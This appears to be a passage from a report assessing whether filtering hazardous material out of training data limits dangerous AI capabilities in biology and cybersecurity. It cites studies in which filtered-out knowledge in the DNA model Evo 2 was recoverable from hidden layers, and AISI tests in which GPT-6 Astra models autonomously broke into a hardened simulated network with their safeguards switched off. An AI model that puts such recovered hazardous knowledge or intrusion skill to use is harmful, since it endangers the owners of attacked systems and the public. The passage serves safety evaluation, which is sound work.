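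*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studied a related ability, in which a model uses facts stated in its earlier training data to explain examples it sees later. A filter that checks documents one at a time cannot easily guard against either ability, since each document may be harmless on its own.

These experiments show that such inference is possible, but the researchers designed the training data so that the evidence determined the answer. Better reasoning will not recover a missing fact if the remaining documents contain no information about it.

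How much a model can learn about the removed viruses from the remaining data depends partly on the biology. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some viral families from the training data had little effect on predictions for the others. They conclude that their models relied on a family's own data to learn about it and did not readily generalize from other families. In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of whether a mutation makes a viral protein unstable less than predictions of how it affects a virus's fitness. Stability depends largely on physical rules that all proteins share, so a model can learn much about it from harmless examples, whereas fitness depends more on the particular virus.

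Training on harmless data can still give a filtered model some of the ability it lacks. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

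Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, reports a more worrying result for Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Tests by Scale AI and several research groups suggest that hazardous knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. Some of it may have come from related organisms. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out about other work on Evo 2, nobody knows how well the model would have performed without the filter, so it is hard to tell how much it removed.

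### Biology and cybersecurity

The case for separation is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity because biology is largely empirical, so less of it can be inferred. Evolution could have produced a different virus with different properties, and often only an experiment can show which mutation matters or which conditions keep a sample alive. A model that has never seen the result can suggest experiments but cannot deduce the outcome. Wallace and colleagues similarly say that many harmful abilities come from combining knowledge of the world, not from reasoning. They add that training gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might therefore increase its abilities further.

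In cybersecurity, an attacker can usually get the evidence they need from the target itself. A program's behavior follows from its code, and someone who can read the code or interact with the running program can find a weakness that nobody has written about. Facts such as a product's known flaws are helpful, but a skilled attacker can do without many of them.

The gpt-oss study shows the difference between the two fields. In security exercises, the fine-tuned model did not try to use the browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. It could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Missing facts evidently did not hold it back, so deleting more facts would have made little difference.

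Models have since gained much of the skill that gpt-oss lacked. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest simulated network, which has strong security controls and no way in planted by its designers. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

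Some of the test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. In separate tests, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* still concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

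No document described the routes into AISI's network, so neither a filter nor the deletion of a store could have removed knowledge of them. Preventing such attacks by removing knowledge would mean removing the underlying skill, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and with finding and fixing security flaws. GRAM's cybersecurity module may hold part of that skill, but its designers did not test whether deleting it prevents attacks.

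Laboratory work also takes skill, so the contrast is only partial. For one of their tests, Wallace and colleagues asked biologists to write down protocols from their own laboratories that were not available online, and to describe what happens when someone gets a step wrong. A model cannot look up the answer, so it has to diagnose the fault from its general understanding of biology. Much of that understanding comes from harmless textbooks and papers, which a filter for hazardous facts would not remove.
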